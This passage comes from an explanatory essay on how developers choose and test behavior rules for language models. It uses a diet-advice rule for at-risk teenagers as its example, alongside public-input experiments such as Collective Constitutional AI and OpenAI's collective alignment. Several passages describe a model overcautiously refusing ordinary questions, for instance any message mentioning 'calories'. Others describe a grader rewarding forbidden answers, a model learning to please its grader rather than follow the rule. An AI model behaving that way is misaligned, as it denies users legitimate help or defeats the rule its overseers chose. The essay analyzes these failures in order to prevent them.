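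Whether the model should consider a user's sex is harder to decide. Eating disorders are more common among girls, so a model that considered sex might protect more people, but it might also lecture girls about questions it simply answers for boys. If the team forbids the model from considering sex, it can test this by sending the same question many times and changing only the user's name. Consistently different answers would mean that the model is considering sex anyway. The team should also vary details that hint at sex, such as the sport a user plays.

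Hard cases can reveal problems in a rule that looks sensible. Tests on past patients showed that New York's ventilator rule would have turned away many people who would have survived with a ventilator. The diet team could write a few dozen difficult questions and ask people with different views to answer them before seeing what the rule requires. For example, a Muslim teenager might ask what to eat before dawn during Ramadan, and the ban on fasting schedules might block a useful answer. If the rule's supporters keep asking for exceptions, they are probably relying on a distinction they haven't written down.

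### Testing the rule before choosing it

The team also has to check that its system does what people agreed to. In Boston, the order in which the computer filled school seats almost cancelled the neighbors' priority. Before training, the team can give an existing model the draft rule as an instruction and ask the rule's writers to mark the answers. If another AI model will grade answers during training, the writers should check its grades too. If the grader gives top marks to an answer that provides the 600-calorie plan after a long warning, training would teach the model to do what the rule forbids.

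Simulated district maps showed that goals many judges had thought incompatible could often be met together. The diet team can check whether its own goals can be met together by testing several drafts on questions from teenagers at risk of an eating disorder and on ordinary questions about food.

| Draft rule | At-risk teenagers who get harmful details | Ordinary questions left unanswered |
|---|---|---|
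| Warn, then answer | 30% | 5% |
| Refuse any message that mentions calories | 12% | 40% |
| Partial help: no calorie targets or fasting schedules | 4% | 15% |
| Refuse all diet questions | 1% | 90% |

Nobody who cares about these two goals should choose the rule about messages that mention calories, because partial help does better on both. The other three drafts are on the trade-off frontier. If each draft's penalty is a weighted average of its two percentages, partial help has the lowest penalty whenever avoiding harmful details gets between 28 and 96 percent of the weight, so people with quite different values could accept it. A team that compared only the first and last drafts would think safety and helpfulness conflicted much more than they do.

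### Making the decision and keeping it open

Some people will still say that safety should count for nearly everything, and for them the exact weight matters. With 95 percent of the weight on avoiding harmful details, partial help ranks first, but with 97 percent, refusing all diet questions does. Few people could say which weight they mean. The kidney committee made more progress when it chose outcomes and had a computer find weights that would produce them.

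The diet team could therefore ask people to imagine 1,000 questions from at-risk teenagers and 10,000 ordinary ones. Refusing everything would keep harmful details from 30 more at-risk teenagers than partial help would, but it would also leave 7,500 more ordinary questions unanswered. If people's weights favor one rule and their choices between outcomes favor another, the team doesn't yet know what they want. The choices are probably better evidence, because people can see what they would be giving up.

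The team should record dissent along with the result. In the kidney exercise, a tie could hide an even split. Recording every small difference would be useless, though. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) reports that when several people rated the same AI answer on five-point scales, their ratings varied in 85.3 percent of cases. But a 4 and a 5 counted as disagreement, and by this standard three people rating at random would disagree 96 percent of the time.

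A useful record would note, for example, that most clinicians on a panel wanted refusal and most teenagers wanted partial help, and include each group's reasons. If the final document doesn't mention any objections, the team will have to rediscover the dispute when users complain.

Someone also has to make the decision and put their name to it. After the transplant network's board overrode its lung committee, patient groups knew whom to ask for an explanation. For the diet rule, the executive in charge of model behavior might decide after hearing from clinicians and teenagers. If team members attribute the decision to the raters or the training data, nobody has taken responsibility for the value judgment.

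Finally, the team should set a review date and decide what it will measure by then. Boston's ineffective walk-zone priority lasted more than a decade. OpenAI describes its Model Spec as an evolving document with a process for changing individual parts. A process helps, but without a date, nothing happens until someone notices a problem. For the diet rule, the team could check after six months how often the model refused ordinary questions and how many adults it treated as teenagers. The review can't do much unless someone has collected these figures by then.

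### What developers have tried

Developers have tried parts of this procedure with members of the public. One experiment contributed a principle to a deployed model's training, and another led to changes in a published specification.

The contributed principle came from 2023 work by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals using Polis, an online platform for large discussions. Moderators cut the 1,127 statements to 275, and participants cast 38,252 votes.

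Software then sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the estimated probabilities that a member of each group would agree with it. A statement with 90 and 85 percent support scores 0.765, while one with 98 and 60 percent scores 0.588. Only statements that scored above about 0.723 went into the public constitution, the list of principles used in training. That cutoff gave the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own, which made the two easier to compare.

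The legal article *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this a kind of majority rule. The method was stricter, because either group could block a principle that most participants supported. The larger problem is that it left out the statements people disagreed about, so nobody had to settle them. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between the chosen principles. Both groups could easily approve "be helpful" and "prevent harm", and the team would still not know how to answer the diet question.

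The moderators also made some value choices while tidying the list. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the chatbot had no way to do so. An AI agent that can send email could report it, so the question would now be serious.

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions they tested, including disability. It did about as well as the other model in language (72.3 percent against 72.4) and math (85.6 against 85.2), and raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists consider the landing real, while the other model refused to answer. These results are good evidence that different written principles can produce different behavior, though the researchers had no direct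 measure of how well either model followed its principles.

Anthropic later drew on this research when it added a principle about respecting disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, according to Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card*.

OpenAI instead asked people to judge specific answers. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where the right behavior is debatable, ranked four answers to each prompt, and explained their choices. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements were concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

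The 80 percent figure may overstate how well the Spec reflects people's preferences. OpenAI had earlier trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so the model could have matched people's choices regardless of what the Spec said. OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals, adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest on principle or as infeasible. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant, and it did not report whether the changes altered its models' behavior.

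Participants also judged answers without weighing the consequences for other people. OpenAI gives the example of erotica, which participants could rate without considering children's safety. The diet team would have the same problem if it asked adults to rank answers without telling them that some users are at-risk teenagers.

In January 2026, OpenAI researchers released a successor, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), that asks people for criteria as well as rankings. *CoVal* pairs disputed prompts with crowd-written rubrics so that developers can see why people preferred an answer. Scores based on these rubrics predicted rankings that had not been used to build them. The scores also revealed differences in behavior among OpenAI's GPT-5 models, but *CoVal* is a way of measuring models, and the researchers did not present it as a change to one.

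Moral graph elicitation, which OpenAI also funded, asks people to describe the values behind their answers. Participants then judge which of two values is wiser in a particular situation, and researchers link these judgments into a graph. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) reports a trial with 500 Americans on three divisive prompts, including one about advice on abortion. Afterward, 89.1 percent felt well represented by the process, and 89 percent thought the final graph was fair.

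On the diet question, someone might start by valuing a teenager's freedom to choose, then decide it is wiser to help the teenager understand why they want to lose weight. That change of mind could resolve a dispute, while a vote would only count the people on each side. But the trial used only three prompts, and people may call a process fair before they have seen a model act on it. The trial produced a proposed training target, and there is no sign that a developer has used it for a deployed model.

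AI can also help people look for a shared position. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, a system called the Habermas Machine turned participants' written opinions into group statements on public issues. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and disagreement within groups fell after AI mediation but not after unmediated discussion, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The AI statements presented the majority's position better but were not significantly better at including the minority's, so a team using such a system would still need a separate record of dissent. The experiments did not involve setting rules for a deployed chatbot.

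Participants in larger consultations can't read thousands of proposals, so some platforms use AI to predict how they would have voted on the ones they didn't see. Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy*, warn that these predictions can exaggerate or suppress support for a proposal, or change how proposals rank. Their data come from four consultations with over 90,000 participants, who cast about 11 votes each. They argue that a model with good overall accuracy can still misrepresent what the group thinks. For example, predicting a small minority's votes badly barely affects accuracy but can hide the minority's position.

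Company surveys have also grown. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes asking 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, and many wanted more time for life outside work. The answers show some of what people hope for, but not what a team should do when two of those hopes conflict. The survey also leaves out people who don't use Claude but may be affected by it.

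### Where the comparison with institutions fails

A computer executes a kidney formula as written, but a language model learns from examples and grades, and what it learns can differ from its specification. In early 2025, *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely a model trained on a constitution follows any particular principle in it. OpenAI acknowledged in October 2026 that its current models did not fully reflect its updated Spec, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026).

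The diet team might agree on partial help and still get a model that refuses any message containing the word "calories", because refusing those messages earned good grades in training. It would refuse to say how many calories are in an apple. The team therefore has to repeat its hard cases and its tests of forbidden inputs on the trained model, with questions not used in training.

Institutions also have trouble getting people to follow a rule. When organ procurement organizations skipped patients on the kidney list, the transplant network could count how often this happened because it had a ranking to check against. But many requests to a chatbot have no agreed right answer, so nobody can count wrong responses in the same way.

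The institutional rules also covered a narrow task. A kidney committee could simulate a year of transplants, but a team training a general model can't list everything people will ask it to do. The team can use the full procedure for a few dozen disputed behaviors and rely on broader principles for the rest. Choosing those behaviors is a value judgment, and people outside the company may see disputes that its staff have missed.

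Identifying everyone with a claim is also harder. The kidney network had a waiting list of patients, while a chatbot's users live in many countries and its answers affect people who never use it. Even the experiments that sought public input left many people out, since Collective Constitutional AI included only Americans who had heard of generative AI and OpenAI's participants had to read English. Either kind of panel could easily miss the Ramadan question.

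In the institutional cases, some of the losing groups had legal power to change the rules. The Age Discrimination Act ended the plan to match kidneys by age, and civil rights complaints changed several states' triage plans. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, the legal scholar Frazier (2026) warns that American attempts to regulate the content of documents like Anthropic's constitution run into the First Amendment's protection of free speech. If courts agree, a developer could publish its rule and invite comments, but no outside body could order it to change a value. Unlike a kidney patient, who depends on the national waiting list, a teenager who gets a useless refusal can try another chatbot. But switching doesn't help someone harmed by another person's use of a model.

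A chatbot can also give two users different answers, whereas a kidney can go to only one patient. The developer may therefore not have to settle every disagreement it finds.

### Leaving values to users, or learning them from judgments

This last difference is a good reason to leave many values to users, such as whether an adult gets blunt or encouraging advice about dieting. Mowshowitz quotes a passage in OpenAI's October 2026 Spec warning that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency and risks "paternalism or worse". The Spec tells the model to help users reflect and then let them decide.

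But many users never change the settings, so they get the developer's default. OpenAI calls defaults powerful and sought public input for that reason. Leaving the choice to users also requires deciding whose choices count. If a 15-year-old asks for a 600-calorie diet, many people would deny that the request settles the matter. OpenAI did not leave that choice to teenagers, since its principles for them put safety first.

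Others would learn values from people's judgments of particular answers. People often judge cases more easily than they state principles, as the Seattle dialysis committee did, and a written rule can't anticipate every case. Anthropic made a related argument for relying on a model's own judgment when it published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, saying models should "generalize and apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules" (Fortune, 2026). A model with good judgment might see that the Ramadan question is harmless even if the diet rule seems to forbid answering it.

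People's judgments of answers, however, are poor evidence of their values. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) examined conversations about values or controversial subjects from PRISM, the multinational preference dataset. People explicitly cited agreement with their values as a reason for preferring an answer in only 11.4 percent of the feedback. General quality mattered more, and people did not steadily cite values more often as the difference in values between the two answers grew. Some may have cared about values without mentioning them, so the true share is probably higher. Even so, a developer who trained on these choices would learn much more about clear writing than about what people value.

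Stated values are also easier to check. The moral graph researchers argue this in *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, where they object to treating people as black boxes whose wishes an AI infers from behavior. When values are explicit, a developer can trace unwanted behavior to a particular situation and correct it. If a model gives a teenager the 600-calorie plan, someone can check whether the rule permitted it or the training failed.

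Broad principles and specific rules can also serve different purposes. *C3AI* cites a finding by Kundu and colleagues that training on a few general principles made models relatively harmless, while specific principles helped steer behavior in finer detail. A team could have the model apply broad principles to most questions about food and write a specific rule for those where people disagree and a wrong answer could hurt a child.
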